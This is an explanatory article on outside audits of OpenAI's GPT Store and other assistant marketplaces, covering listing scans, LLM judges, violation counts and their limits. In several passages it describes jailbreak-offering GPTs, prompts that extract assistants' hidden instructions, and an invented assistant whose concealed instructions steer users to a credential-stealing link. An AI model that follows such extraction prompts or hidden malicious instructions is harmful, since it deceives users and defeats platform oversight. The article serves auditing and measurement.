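# Audits of custom GPT marketplaces for policy violations and hidden misbehaviour

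## Custom GPTs, the GPT Store and what an outside auditor can see

A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, set up for a particular purpose, such as tutoring in algebra or planning a hike. Its builder, a person or company, writes instructions for it, attaches files and switches on tools. The underlying model, or base model, stays as OpenAI trained it. OpenAI introduced custom GPTs in November 2023 and in January 2024 opened the GPT Store, a public marketplace where builders could offer them to other ChatGPT users.

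Researchers and reporters with no special access have since audited that store and several like it. They looked for assistants that break the store owner's rules, collect data that no privacy policy mentions, or steer people to malicious websites. How much they could establish depended on which parts of an assistant an outsider can inspect and which rules were in force on the day of the inspection.

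### How a builder makes a custom GPT

Building a custom GPT takes no programming. OpenAI's help page *Creating and editing GPTs* lists two methods. In the conversational builder, a person describes the assistant they want and ChatGPT drafts the configuration. In the configuration view, the person fills in the fields directly. Both methods produce the same kind of saved configuration.

The core of a custom GPT is its instructions, written in ordinary prose, which set out what the assistant should do, how it should answer and what it should avoid. ChatGPT applies them to every conversation with that GPT. The builder can also upload up to 20 "knowledge" files, each up to 512 MB, which the model uses as reference material. Built-in tools, which OpenAI calls capabilities, let the assistant search the web, generate images, edit long documents or run calculations in code. The builder also adds a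 name, a description and some conversation starters, which are example questions for users to click.

An Action connects the assistant to an outside service through an API, the interface one program uses to request data or work from another. Actions take more work from the builder, who has to define that interface in technical form. OpenAI's *Introducing GPTs* (2023) suggested connecting a travel database, a user's email inbox or an online shop. During a chat the model fills in the request from what the user has written, and ChatGPT sends it to the service.

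According to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*, builders cannot read users' conversations, so an Action is the main channel through which a user's words can reach a builder or third party. In 2023 OpenAI told users that "you choose whether data can be sent to that API". The wording on the current help page is looser. Depending on the set-up, ChatGPT "may ask you to approve" a request before sending it. OpenAI adds that it does not audit or control how outside services use or store the data.

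Custom GPTs carry no memory from one chat to the next, so a tester can start every conversation from the same point. The underlying model can change, however. Builders can recommend a model, users can often pick another, and when OpenAI retires a model from ChatGPT, it switches the affected custom GPTs to a similar one. By 13 February 2026, OpenAI had retired GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the original GPT-5 from ChatGPT. A custom GPT tested on GPT-4o in 2024 therefore runs on a different model now, even if the builder never changed its instructions.

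### Publication and the store

OpenAI had promised the store for November 2023. Axios reported in *OpenAI debuts its GPT Store for custom chatbots* (2024) that it opened late, on 10 January 2024. By then users had created over 3 million custom GPTs, according to OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store*. That figure includes GPTs that users kept private, so it is a poor estimate of the public store's size and a poor denominator for violation rates.

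At first only paying subscribers could use the store; today any signed-in user can open a custom GPT. A leaderboard ranked popular assistants in categories such as writing, programming and education. OpenAI also said it would pay builders in the United States according to how much people used their assistants, which gave those builders a reason to attract more users.

When publishing, a builder chooses one of the sharing levels in OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs*, which range from invite-only, through anyone with the link, to the store. Assistants shared only by link do not appear in the store, so an audit that samples the store misses them. A store assistant needs a category and a builder profile with a name or a verified website. For personal accounts, OpenAI verifies the profile through billing details or proof of domain ownership. The builder may also have to confirm that the assistant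 meets OpenAI's requirements, and every public Action needs a valid link to a privacy policy.

Builders can change a custom GPT after publishing it by editing a draft and clicking "Update". The version history is in the editor, where outsiders cannot see it. Two audits of the same listing a month apart may therefore cover different assistants without anyone noticing.

### Retirement and the move to plugins

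Custom GPTs are now close to being discontinued. OpenAI no longer lets people create or publish new ones on personal accounts (Free, Go, Plus or Pro). The restriction was in place by 18 August 2026, when a post in OpenAI's user forum, *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026), quoted it from the help pages. Creation ended on 26 October in affected Enterprise workspaces, which companies run for their staff.

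OpenAI has scheduled the standard retirement of custom GPTs for 11 December 2026. FedRAMP workspaces, which operate under the US government's security programme for cloud services, and workspaces for which OpenAI has approved a deferral keep theirs until 28 February 2027. OpenAI has already moved that later date once, from the 11 February given in an end-of-October copy of its *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces*. *Retiro de GPT personalizados* (Blanco, 2026), an article for a web-hosting company's customers, notes that a deferral does not by itself preserve the right to create new assistants.

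A GPT's retirement date depends on where its builder created it. According to OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ*, if someone on a personal account uses a public GPT from an affected Enterprise workspace, that GPT is retired when the workspace's other GPTs are, whatever plan the user has. Some public GPTs from workspaces with a deferral may therefore remain available eleven weeks longer than the rest. For nearly all the others, 11 December is the last day an outsider can repeat an audit on the original GPT.

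Plugins are replacing custom GPTs. OpenAI had used the name before, for a 2023 "plugins beta", and built Actions on what it learned from it. In the 2026 version, users stay in ordinary ChatGPT, which loads a plugin's instructions, reference files and connected apps when a task needs them. According to Info Data's *OpenAI manda in pensione i GPT personalizzati* (2026), when a GPT is converted, its instructions become a "skill" inside the plugin, conversation starters may not transfer, and builders will often have to recreate custom Actions through connectors that OpenAI supports or through servers that follow MCP, a common standard for linking models to tools.

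Existing users do not automatically get access to the replacement plugin. According to OpenAI's notice, as reported in enlinea.pe's *ChatGPT* (2026), a builder can give people the plugin directly as a ZIP file or submit it to a public directory, where OpenAI reviews submissions and does not accept all of them. Instructions and files carry over in the migration, so a prohibited purpose that a builder wrote into them can carry over too. However, auditors will have to trace again the data flows they had traced through Actions.

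### The rules that auditors test against

Custom GPTs fall under OpenAI's general usage policies, and those in the GPT Store must also meet its brand guidelines. The current policy took effect on 20 November 2026. *Usage policies* (2026) bans "academic dishonesty" without defining it. It also forbids "attempts to compromise the privacy of others", such as profiling people or distributing their sensitive information without authorisation.

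Clauses this short leave much to the tester's judgement. For example, two judges might disagree about whether an assistant that rewrites a student's paragraphs is a cheating tool or a writing aid, and the policy text would not settle the disagreement.

The clauses on privacy and academic dishonesty both look stable. The October 2025 version already listed academic dishonesty (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *We're updating our Usage Policies* summarises the November 2026 changes to the rules on training rival models, children and teenagers, high-stakes uses, national security and companies that resell access to OpenAI's models, and it mentions neither privacy nor academic dishonesty. The change to the rules on high-stakes uses probably matters most for custom GPTs. The 2025 text forbade automating "high-stakes decisions" without human review, while OpenAI now forbids automating "high-stakes actions",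 which include transactions and submissions. An assistant with an Action can carry out both.

Several audits count custom GPTs built to act as a girlfriend or boyfriend as violations, under a rule on romantic companionship from the store's early period. The 2026 policy has no such rule. According to OpenAI's changelog, the company updated the policy on 10 January 2024, the day the store opened, to give "more service-specific guidance", and on 29 October 2025 it moved to "a universal set of policies across OpenAI products and services". The companionship rule applied only to custom GPTs, so it was probably dropped in October 2025, though the changelog does not mention it by name.

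The ban on sexual content seems to have narrowed too. In 2023 OpenAI said its review should keep "adult themes" out of circulation, along with fraud and hateful content. The current policy bans sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content and anything that sexualises or endangers minors, but has no general ban on adult themes. So a romance assistant that an auditor counted as a violation in 2024 may comply with the 2026 policy, while an essay-writing service still violates it. Comparing violation rates across years therefore requires knowing which policy each auditor applied.

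OpenAI's 2026 policy also forbids some uses that bear on auditing, including "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards", but it defines neither phrase. In a passage about training other models, it permits "model evaluation and benchmarking". Auditors are clearly allowed to read public listings. It is much less clear that they may send thousands of prohibited requests to strangers' assistants without OpenAI's agreement, and they can lose access if they break the rules.

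### Platform review as OpenAI describes it

When OpenAI announced custom GPTs, it said it had set up new systems to check them against its usage policies. When the GPT Store opened, OpenAI added that the process "includes both human and automated review" and that users can report GPTs to the company.

OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* gives the fullest account of how the company checks custom GPTs. OpenAI runs automated tools over them, including its moderation API, which classifies text by type of harm. If the tools find a problem, OpenAI can stop the GPT's distribution, and the builder may then edit the configuration or appeal. OpenAI bans builders' accounts only for egregious behaviour, and then only "in a very limited set of circumstances". It uses both automated systems and a trained team of experts to handle reports from users.

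As OpenAI currently describes the process, human review begins when somebody complains. OpenAI writes that an assistant "may be checked automatically" before it goes public, which stops short of saying that every assistant is checked. It describes no second check when a builder updates a live assistant, though it may well run one. An update is therefore an obvious place for a builder to try to get something past the review.

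OpenAI requires a valid privacy policy URL for Actions, but does not commit in its published description to comparing that policy with the data the Action collects.

OpenAI's *Appealing a GPT restricted from sharing* says that builders can appeal when OpenAI restricts their assistant. Until OpenAI decides or the builder withdraws the appeal, the builder can use the assistant privately but cannot edit or share it. OpenAI gives no figures for how many assistants it checks or blocks, which is why outsiders set out to measure the results.

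### What a stranger can see

How a custom GPT is shared determines which parts of it are visible. Inside a company workspace, a builder can give colleagues the "Can view settings" permission, which lets them see the whole configuration. OpenAI does not offer that permission for GPTs in the store, so people who access them there can only chat.

| Part | Open to an outsider | Closed to an outsider |
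|---|---|---|
| Listing | Name, icon, description, category, capabilities, conversation starters, rating, usage count, builder profile | Drafts and earlier versions |
| Instructions | Whatever the model repeats in a chat | The full text |
| Knowledge files | Passages that turn up in answers | The files |
| Actions | The specification (the service's address and the data fields it accepts) and the link to a privacy policy | What the service does with the data it receives |
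| Answers | Replies in the auditor's own chats | Other users' chats |
| Platform review | Whether the assistant is still in the store | Checks, user reports and reasons for a removal |

Action specifications are the only machine-readable part of an assistant's inner workings that auditors can collect in bulk. A field labelled "email" in a specification is firm evidence that the service is set up to accept an email address. The assistant's answers are weaker evidence, because it can refuse a question in one chat and comply in the next, and its response depends heavily on how the question is worded.

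The last row of the table limits every claim about enforcement. When an assistant disappears from the store, OpenAI may have removed it after a review, or its builder may have deleted it or made it private.

### One invented assistant, examined from outside

An imaginary custom GPT, Campus Companion, is listed as "a study partner for busy students", and one of its conversation starters is "Write my history essay so it sounds like me". The builder's hidden instructions tell the model to write whole assignments on request and to recommend a certain free plagiarism checker whenever a user worries about detection. An Action sends drafts to an outside grammar service. The Action's specification also has fields for the user's name and email address, but the service's privacy policy mentions only the text of the drafts.

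An auditor can find announced misuse from the listings alone, because builders advertise it there. The auditor collects thousands of listings and decides which ones offer something prohibited, either by reading them or by using an LLM judge, a language model that is given a rule and a text and decides whether the text breaks the rule. Campus Companion fails because of its conversation starter. If the builder had left out that line, the assistant would have passed, though it would have behaved exactly the same. A listing also doesn't prove that the assistant does what the builder promises, because the base model may refuse.

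An auditor can find rule-breaking answers only by talking to the assistant, for example by asking Campus Companion for an essay to hand in under a student's own name and judging the reply. This method can catch violations even when the assistant's listing breaks no rules and its builder meant no harm. But plain ChatGPT might be just as likely to write the essay, so the violation may not be the builder's fault. To find out what the builder contributed, the auditor has to put the same request to the base model without the builder's instructions and compare the two replies.

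An auditor can check for undisclosed data collection without using the chat, by comparing the Action's specification with the privacy policy. Campus Companion's specification has fields for a name and an email address, and the policy mentions neither. The developer may have pasted in a template policy and forgotten about it. The specification also doesn't show how often names and email addresses leave ChatGPT, or what happens to them afterwards.

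A hidden malicious purpose is the hardest of the four targets to detect. If the free plagiarism checker is a page that steals passwords, neither the listing nor the Action's specification will reveal it, and an auditor who asks only for essays may never see the link. An auditor can coax the model into repeating its instructions and compare them with the public description, but the model generates that text, so it may be incomplete or partly made up. An auditor can also gather the links that assistants give to users and check them against lists of known malicious sites, which works only if someone has already listed the site. Even if a link proves malicious, the auditor still may not know whether the builder planted it or copied it from somewhere without checking.

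## Counting assistants whose listings advertise prohibited uses

Anyone who can search the GPT Store can count the assistants whose listings advertise a prohibited purpose. Reporters did so within days of the store's opening in January 2024. Academic researchers then examined larger collections, and by the autumn they had used an LLM judge to score more than 750,000 listings. The totals range from eight assistants to nearly 8,000, with one count at 2,051. They differ mostly because the teams searched different sets of listings, applied different OpenAI rules and settled doubtful cases differently.

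### Reporters with a search box

Quartz, a business news site, was the first to report that users had taken only two days to break the store's ban on assistants "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship". A search for "girlfriend" returned at least eight chatbots that posed as virtual companions, according to BOOM, an Indian news site that relayed the story. The Decoder, a news site about AI, repeated some of the names, including "Korean Girlfriend" and "Virtual Sweetheart". Mashable ran similar searches four days after Quartz, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new AI store is struggling to keep a lid on all the AI girlfriends* noted that some of the earlier results had disappeared by then.

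OpenAI told the news site Futurism that it removes violators "as we see them". Al-Sibai reports in *OpenAI Failing to Destroy Contraband AI Girlfriends Flooding GPT Store* that new searches for "girlfriend", "romantic" and "horny" still turned up obvious violations. One of them, "Nadia, my girlfriend", had been online for two months according to its listing, so it predated the store. If OpenAI checked existing assistants before opening the store, it missed one whose name stated its prohibited purpose.

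*OpenAI GPT Store has a problem with political chatbots and spam* (2024), an article in The Decoder updated from January to March, found several Donald Trump chatbots in the store. OpenAI had just cut off Delphi, a start-up whose chatbot imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips, for breaking its ban on political campaigning. One of the Trump chatbots, "Talk with Donald - 2024", listed "Nuke Russia" and "Don't pay Taxes" among its conversation starters and called Joe Biden a "total disaster". It was gone by 29 January, though The Decoder could not establish whether OpenAI or the builder had removed it. Similar chatbots stayed up, with only about 60 to 200 chats each in early February. OpenAI did not answer repeated questions until March, when it said it had introduced "a new review system" with human and automated checks. It had announced much the same thing when the store opened.

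TechCrunch surveyed the store more widely in March 2024. According to *GPT Store Shows Lax Moderation*, a summary from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, the survey found assistants that promised to "jailbreak" ChatGPT, or get round OpenAI's safeguards. Some worked at the time but later stopped working. Humanizer Pro, which offered to rewrite text so that AI detectors would miss it, ranked second in the store's Writing category. Other assistants played trademarked characters without apparent permission, or spoke as Elon Musk or Joe Rogan. Many of the Musk and Rogan imitations were plainly satire, and OpenAI allowed assistants to answer in a real person's style as long as they did not impersonate that person, so it is hard to tell how many broke a rule.

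Gizmodo's *Porn Generators, Cheating Tools, and ‘Expert’ Medical Advice* (September 2024) had the longest list, with more than 100 assistants that appeared to violate the rules on sexual content, cheating, legal and medical advice, gambling, fake reviews and romantic companionship. Bypass Turnitin Detection, which was advertised as a way to fool the plagiarism checker Turnitin, and DoctorGPT, which offered medical advice, each had over 25,000 uses. On 2 September the store's front page promoted at least three apparent violators: a "Therapist – Psychologist", a diet and fitness coach with a claimed PhD, and BypassGPT, which had more than 50,000 uses and helped users evade AI detectors.

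After Gizmodo sent OpenAI the list, the pornography generators, deepfake tools and betting advisers disappeared from the store. Many others, including popular cheating tools and medical advisers, were still there when Gizmodo published its article. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had "taken action against those that violate our policies" and otherwise repeated OpenAI's standard description of its review. Nobody explained why the cheating tools had stayed. OpenAI may have judged that they broke no rule, or may not yet have acted on them.

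None of these checks measures how common violations were. A search for "NSFW" can find pornography generators, but it gives no information about the several hundred thousand assistants it does not return. The reporters did show that violations were easy to find and that OpenAI was promoting some of the violating assistants. This reflects worse on OpenAI's review than a few violating assistants that users rarely saw would have.

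### Eight violations in a thousand assistants

To calculate a rate of violations, researchers have to examine a fixed set of assistants and count how many break the rules. Su, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *GPT Store Mining and Analysis*, picked 1,000 assistants from the store, mainly to test how easily attackers could make them leak their instructions or files. They also checked by hand for what they called policy-violating services, meaning assistants that openly state that they offer something OpenAI prohibits.

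They found eight. Two were romantic companions (Girlfriend Luna and Virtual Sweetheart) and two dealt with gambling (Slot Machine Scout and Roulette). The others were Write Academic Paper, which they classed as academic fraud, a Mickey Mouse character with copyright problems, an Anti-Communist GPT and a VulgarBot. A "Virtual Sweetheart" had already appeared in Quartz's January story. If it was the same assistant, it was still listed at least two months after that story.

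Eight in 1,000 is 0.8%, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.4% to 1.6% if the sample had been random. But Su and colleagues favoured assistants with plenty of usage data and those that could analyse data, run code or handle files, because these features mattered for the attacks they were testing. A girlfriend bot needs none of those features, so the selection may have left out many of the assistants most likely to break the rules. Popular assistants, however, may attract more builders with something to sell. The selection could therefore have made the estimate too low or too high, and the interval accounts only for random sampling error.

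The eight cases are missing from the revised paper, which Su, Zhao and colleagues (2025) published under the same title. In January 2025 they had collected 722,349 working assistants, and they used a language model to flag violations in six topics: 2,800 cases in politics, 1,659 in gambling, 1,573 in adult content, 1,119 in drugs, 499 in offensive speech and 279 in copyright. These total 7,929, but they do not state how many assistants the model examined. If each case is one assistant, the model must have examined more than the 2,005 assistants that the team tested with attack prompts, because it flagged 2,800 for politics alone. If it examined the whole collection and flagged no assistant twice, the rate would be 1.1%.

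There are still reasons to distrust that rate. Su and colleagues illustrate their political category with the keywords "Election", "Democracy" and "Government", and their drugs category with "Prescription" and "Medical treatment". OpenAI banned campaigning and lobbying but never banned talking about government, so the model may well have flagged assistants for their subject rather than for a prohibited purpose. Su and colleagues report checking 2,000 samples by hand and finding the model right every time. A perfect score is surprising in a task on which trained readers often disagree, and the paper gives no measure of agreement between checkers.

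### How GPTracker searched the whole store

The most careful count comes from *GPTRACKER*, a paper by Shen, Shen and colleagues for the 2025 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They built a tool to track the GPT Store over time, and they call an assistant "misused" if its name, description or conversation starters openly show a purpose that OpenAI prohibits. The term is slightly misleading because it can apply to an assistant that nobody has used.

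OpenAI never offered a full list of the store's contents. The home page showed about 200 featured or trending assistants, and users could reach the rest only by searching. Shen and colleagues therefore took the 10,000 most common English words, used a program to search the store for each one, and saved the listing of every assistant that appeared in the results. They repeated the crawl every two weeks from 26 March 2024. If an assistant from an earlier round was missing from a new one, the program opened its web address to check whether it was still available. The first round found 511,479 assistants. After the sixteenth, on 23 October, the total was 755,297.

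That total only approximates the store's size. It includes assistants that had left the store by October. It excludes any that OpenAI or their builders had withdrawn in the eleven weeks between the opening and the first crawl, when some of the girlfriend bots disappeared. An assistant described only in Korean could enter the collection only if the store's search engine returned it for an English word. Two days before the first crawl, The Decoder cited an independent statistics project that counted a little over 330,000 public assistants, far fewer than the crawl then found. However, Su and colleagues gathered 722,349 assistants in January 2025, partly by following links from third-party directories, which suggests that GPTracker's total is of the right order of magnitude.

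### Which rules the scan applied

Shen and colleagues condensed OpenAI's policies into eleven "forbidden scenarios", following a list from an earlier study. Several are broader than their names suggest. Fraud includes plagiarism and academic dishonesty as well as scams, spam and fake reviews. Economic Harm includes gambling, payday lending and multi-level marketing. Physical Harm ranges from weapons development to content that encourages self-harm. The remaining scenarios are Illegal Activity, child sexual abuse material, Hate Speech, Malware, Pornography, Political Lobbying, Privacy Violation and Government Decision, which concerns the use of AI in policing, criminal justice, migration and asylum.

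Shen and colleagues dropped the earlier list's scenarios for legal opinions, financial advice and health consultations because OpenAI's guidance on them had become unclear and they feared false alarms. The choice was defensible, but it removed much of what the press had complained about. Of the three apparent violators that Gizmodo found on the front page, only BypassGPT falls under any of the eleven scenarios.

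Romantic companionship has no scenario of its own either. The researchers counted some companions as pornography, which they defined to include erotic chat and dating apps, and "girlfriend" is one of the most distinctive words in the listings they classified that way. A non-sexual virtual girlfriend fit none of the scenarios, though it broke OpenAI's rules of the time just as clearly. Unlicensed cartoon characters and profanity in an assistant's name also fit none, even though the paper mentions that OpenAI prohibited profane names.

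### From 755,297 listings to 2,051

Shen and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, as an LLM judge for the first sorting. They gave it a table describing the scenarios, along with an assistant's name, description and conversation starters, and asked it to list the scenarios that the assistant violated, each with a risk score between 0 and 1. They ran every query three times and averaged the scores because a language model can give different answers to the same question.

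They had tried simpler methods. Grouping listings automatically by topic produced 5,544 topics but left about 249,000 assistants ungrouped. They also measured how similar a listing's wording was to the description of a scenario. On hand-labelled listings, that method was right about half the time, no better than chance. It does poorly on pairs such as "detect AI-generated fake news" and "generate fake news", which share most of their words but have opposite purposes. A language model can usually distinguish the two. It may also recognise "kuda77" as an Indonesian gambling site, and it can handle listings in many languages.

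To choose a cut-off for the scores, the researchers labelled a sample of listings by hand. They drew 50 at random from each 0.05-wide band of scores between 0.5 and 1.0, except for the top band, which supplied only nine. Two researchers labelled all 459, using Google Translate for languages they did not know. They agreed on 81.70% of the listings and settled the rest by discussion. They labelled about half of the sample as misused.

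They chose a cut-off of 0.70. At that level, the readers considered 74.1% of the listings the judge flagged to be misused (its precision), and the judge flagged 83.1% of all the listings in the sample that they considered misused (its recall). A stricter cut-off of 0.90 would have raised precision to 81.4% but cut recall to 20.8%. These figures probably overstate the judge's performance slightly, because the researchers picked both the cut-off and the best of three prompts on the same 459 listings. Asking the judge for a "confidence score" instead of a "risk score", in an otherwise identical prompt, lowered precision to 66.4%.

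Across the whole collection, 3,166 assistants passed the cut-off. Some appeared to violate several rules, so there were 3,515 pairs of an assistant and a rule. Two of the researchers then read all of these listings and kept a pair only if both thought the assistant violated the rule. They rejected about a third of the judge's candidates, leaving 2,051 assistants in 2,277 pairs.

A sample of 120 rejected candidates shows where the judge went wrong. The readers saw no sign of misuse in 63 of them, including one called "Code Generator". Another 26 were designed to prevent misuse, for example by detecting scams. The word-matching method had failed because of the same confusion. A further 22 were games or fiction, and the other nine had listings with too little information to assess.

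The two readers agreed on 85.66% of the candidates, and Shen and colleagues sorted 120 of the disputed ones by the cause of the disagreement. Forty were legitimate assistants that someone could misuse, such as a cybersecurity helper with "generate malware" as a conversation starter. Thirty-eight had an alarming name, such as "Poison Maker", but harmless conversation starters. Another 37 were named after a real or fictional criminal, such as the murderer Ted Bundy, and the last five invited users to "break" the assistant itself. A different pair of readers would probably have produced a somewhat different total.

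### What the listings offered

The readers found no child sexual abuse material, which left ten scenarios. The table below gives Shen and colleagues' figures, with some of the words that most distinguished the listings in each scenario. The ten rows add up to 2,277 assistants, more than the total, because an assistant can appear in several rows.

| Scenario | Distinctive words | Assistants | Builders | Average uses |
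|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal Activity | hwid, spoofer, bypass, hacking | 710 | 560 | 361 |
| Fraud | netus ai, ai detection, undetectable | 544 | 396 | 578 |
| Economic Harm | sports betting, odds, gambling | 338 | 297 | 172 |
| Pornography | sex, onlyfans, girlfriend | 174 | 159 | 521 |
| Physical Harm | military, weapon, gun | 156 | 128 | 57 |
| Malware | malware, hack, pentester | 148 | 137 | 252 |
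| Hate Speech | insult, andrew tate, evilgpt | 123 | 119 | 129 |
| Privacy Violation | find, scrape, information | 50 | 47 | 116 |
| Political Lobbying | campaign, lobbying | 26 | 26 | 59 |
| Government Decision | migration, asylum, immigration law | 8 | 8 | 95 |
| All | | 2,051 | 1,634 | 361 |

The distinctive words suggest less serious misuse than the scenario names do. "Hwid" and "spoofer" refer to programs that disguise a computer's hardware identity, typically so that a banned player can return to an online game. The Fraud listings focus heavily on making AI-written text pass as human, often for schoolwork. Much of Economic Harm is sports betting. Some offers were more serious, including an assistant under Illegal Activity with the conversation starter "How can I cross borders without legal permission?"

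Some of the smaller categories look unreliable. OpenAI's rule on migration concerned high-risk decisions by governments, but the words "law clerk", "lawyer" and "canada" in the eight Government Decision listings suggest that at least some were meant for applicants or their advisers. There were 26 cases of political lobbying, compared with 2,800 political cases in the revised paper by Su and colleagues. The dates differ by only a few months, so the hundredfold gap must come mostly from what the two teams counted as political.

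All the counts reflect OpenAI's rules as they stood in 2024, and the Pornography figure would probably change most under the current policy.

### Who built them

The 2,051 assistants came from 1,634 builders, of whom 1,509 (92.35%) had made only one. The other 125 builders made the remaining 542, about a quarter of the total. Shen and colleagues counted each builder account as one builder, so a person with several accounts is counted more than once.

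The most productive account published 97 assistants in four hours on 11 January 2024, the day after the store opened. All of them promised to get text past AI detectors. If the readers placed all 97 under Fraud, as seems likely, this account published 18% of the assistants in that category. The number of listings is therefore a poor guide to how many people broke the rules, and a platform that reviewed accounts could remove many of the violating assistants with very few decisions.

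Most of these builders do not seem to have tried to hide. Builders can link their profile to accounts elsewhere after proving that they own them. Those with a misused assistant did so slightly more often than other builders (7.77% against 5.45% for LinkedIn, and 6.18% against 2.68% for GitHub, a site where programmers share code). Some may have been promoting a product. Others may not have known that they were breaking a rule, or may have seen similar assistants near the top of the store and concluded that OpenAI tolerated them.

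Shen and colleagues found that 49.10% of the misused assistants were listed under "Other" or had no category, 7.5 percentage points more than among ordinary assistants. They suggest that the builders were reluctant to reveal their purpose. That is hard to believe, because the scan caught these assistants by the purpose they revealed. An honest builder of a betting adviser would also naturally choose "Other", since the store's categories include Writing, Education and Productivity but no obvious match for betting.

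The paper counts 1,739 misused assistants in English (84.79%), followed by 130 in Korean and 73 in Spanish. However, 1,739 is the sum of the English figures for the ten scenarios, so an assistant that broke two rules is counted twice. As a share of the 2,277 assistant-scenario pairs, English comes to 76% and Korean to 5.7%. Korean is still overrepresented, since only 2.08% of ordinary assistants were in that language, and 77 of the 130 Korean cases fell under Fraud. The paper offers no explanation. Because the scan used English search words, it could easily have missed more assistants in some languages than in others, so the ranking is weak evidence of which countries' builders were more likely to break the rules.

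### How much people used them

Misused assistants averaged 361 uses each. Shen and colleagues name Pornography as the most used scenario, with an average of 521, but their table lists a higher average for Fraud, 578.

Use was much more uneven than either average suggests. A single assistant, whose name begins "Undetectable AI", had 300,000 uses and ranked 18th in the world in the Writing category. That is roughly 40% of the 740,000 or so uses that the average implies for all 2,051 assistants. If it belongs under Fraud, as its purpose suggests, the other 543 assistants in that scenario averaged fewer than 30 uses each.

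The Fraud total leaves only about 14,000 uses for assistants other than "Undetectable AI". But in September 2024, while GPTracker was still collecting data, Gizmodo found BypassGPT with more than 50,000 uses and Bypass Turnitin Detection with more than 25,000. Both were detector-evasion tools and should have counted as Fraud. Either the scan missed two of the best-known cheating tools in the store, or the researchers calculated the averages from older usage figures. The paper doesn't give enough detail to tell which. If the tools are missing, the scan is weakest on popular assistants, which matter most to users because a handful of them reach more people than thousands of obscure ones.

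Most ordinary assistants were obscure too, with 89.42% having 100 uses or fewer. The later figures from Su and colleagues imply an average of about 770 conversations for assistants with a store category. The two collections differ in date and method, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that advertising a prohibited purpose attracted many users. Users left no reviews for 68.06% of the misused assistants, and their reviews of the rest were less favourable on average than those of ordinary assistants. Pornography had the lowest average rating, 3.66 out of 5, perhaps because the base model refused to provide what the listings promised.

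### Actions and other tools

Ninety of the misused assistants (4.39%) had an Action, compared with 2.58% of ordinary assistants. The difference is too large to be chance if each assistant is an independent case, but some builders publish many similar assistants, which weakens that assumption. Shen and colleagues suggest that builders use Actions to bring in material that the base model would not produce by itself, and their test conversations partly support this.

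Of the assistants that advertised a prohibited purpose, 95.61% had no Actions and relied on written instructions, uploaded files and the tools that OpenAI supplied to everyone. They had web browsing and image generation switched on slightly less often than ordinary assistants. A similar share had knowledge files (21.89%, against 23.80% of ordinary assistants), but words such as "hacking" and "penetration testing" were more common in the titles of their files. A platform that concentrated its checks on assistants with Actions because they seemed riskier would miss almost all advertised misuse.

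### Why the true share is probably higher than 0.27%

The 2,051 assistants make up 0.27% of the 755,297, or about one in 370. Shen and colleagues call their count a conservative lower bound because of what it omits. The size of several of these omissions can be estimated at least roughly.

Requiring both readers to agree had a small effect on the share of assistants counted as violating. The readers agreed on 85.66% of 3,515 pairs, so they disagreed on about 500. Even if every disputed pair were a real violation by a different assistant, the share would rise only to 0.34%.

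The cut-off of 0.70 probably had a larger effect. In the hand-labelled sample, about 39 of the 200 listings with scores between 0.50 and 0.70 were misused, nearly one in five. The sample contained equal numbers from most score bands, but the store presumably had far more assistants with middling scores than with high ones. If so, the judge missed a larger share of the violators than the sample's 83.1% recall suggests. The paper does not give the number of assistants in each band, so readers cannot calculate how much larger.

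Below a score of 0.5 the uncertainty is greater still, because the labelled sample contained no assistants in that range. Shen and colleagues read 120 randomly chosen assistants that the judge had passed as harmless and found no misuse. This suggests the judge is generally competent, but the sample is too small to show how many rare cases it misses. Finding none in 120 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 2.5%, or nearly 19,000 missed assistants across the store. The real number is very likely far smaller, but this check cannot show that. When the researchers searched the passed assistants for "jailbreak", they found four misused ones, three of them with a score of 0.69.

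Even careful scoring would miss assistants whose builders leave the prohibited purpose out of the listing. GPTracker's separate scan of web domains found some of these assistants, which had ordinary descriptions and links to malicious sites, but only because their builders had left the links visible.

The count could also be too high. The readers judged the text of the listings by their own understanding of the rules, and OpenAI might have allowed some of the betting tipsters or immigration helpers. The 0.27% is a lower bound on advertised misuse only if one accepts the readers' judgments.

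Differences in the rules explain much of the apparent gap between 0.27% and the 0.8% from the earlier hand review. At least four of that review's eight violators (the two girlfriends, Mickey Mouse and VulgarBot) match none of GPTracker's scenarios. Excluding those four leaves four in 1,000, or 0.4%. Again generously assuming a random sample, the 95% interval is roughly 0.2% to 1.0%, which includes 0.27%.

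## Comparing descriptions with instructions across several assistant stores

An auditor can compare an assistant's public description with its hidden instructions to find what the builder left out of the listing. Hou, Zhao and Wang did this for six stores in *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores*, published at the same 2025 symposium as GPTracker. They call a custom assistant an "LLM app", where LLM stands for large language model.

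They report 15,414 assistants with misleading descriptions and 15,996 with harmful content, each more than seven times GPTracker's count of 2,051. Most of these assistants came from outside OpenAI's store, and neither total exactly matches its label.

### Six stores, unevenly open

Over five months the team collected 786,036 assistants. They obtained the instructions of 57,317, or 7.29%.

| Store | Owner | Assistants collected | Instructions obtained | Share |
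|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Store | OpenAI | 663,119 | 22,961 | 3.5% |
| Coze | ByteDance | 51,918 | 1,491 | 2.9% |
| FlowGPT | FlowGPT | 34,345 | 24,983 | 72.7% |
| Poe | Quora | 16,544 | 6,063 | 36.6% |
| Cici | ByteDance | 13,060 | 0 | 0% |
| Character.AI | Character Technologies | 7,050 | 1,819 | 25.8% |

On FlowGPT, Poe, Coze and Character.AI, the team read the assistants' public instructions. FlowGPT, for one, lets builders choose whether to make their instructions public. Builders with something to hide would presumably keep theirs private, so these samples probably contain less deceit than the stores do. In the GPT Store, the team used prompts to coax assistants into repeating their instructions, then discarded refusals and checked that the answers were consistent. This method over-represents assistants whose builders did little to protect their instructions.

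Character.AI, where users chat with invented or borrowed characters, had by far the most traffic of the six stores for which visits are known. *LLM App Store Analysis* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) reports 200 million or more visits a month, against 27 million for Poe and 3 million for Coze. Hou and colleagues collected only 7,050 of its characters, by searching for 232 words associated with harm. Their figures for Character.AI therefore describe the results of those searches and are weak evidence about the whole store.

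### Three classes and the checks behind them

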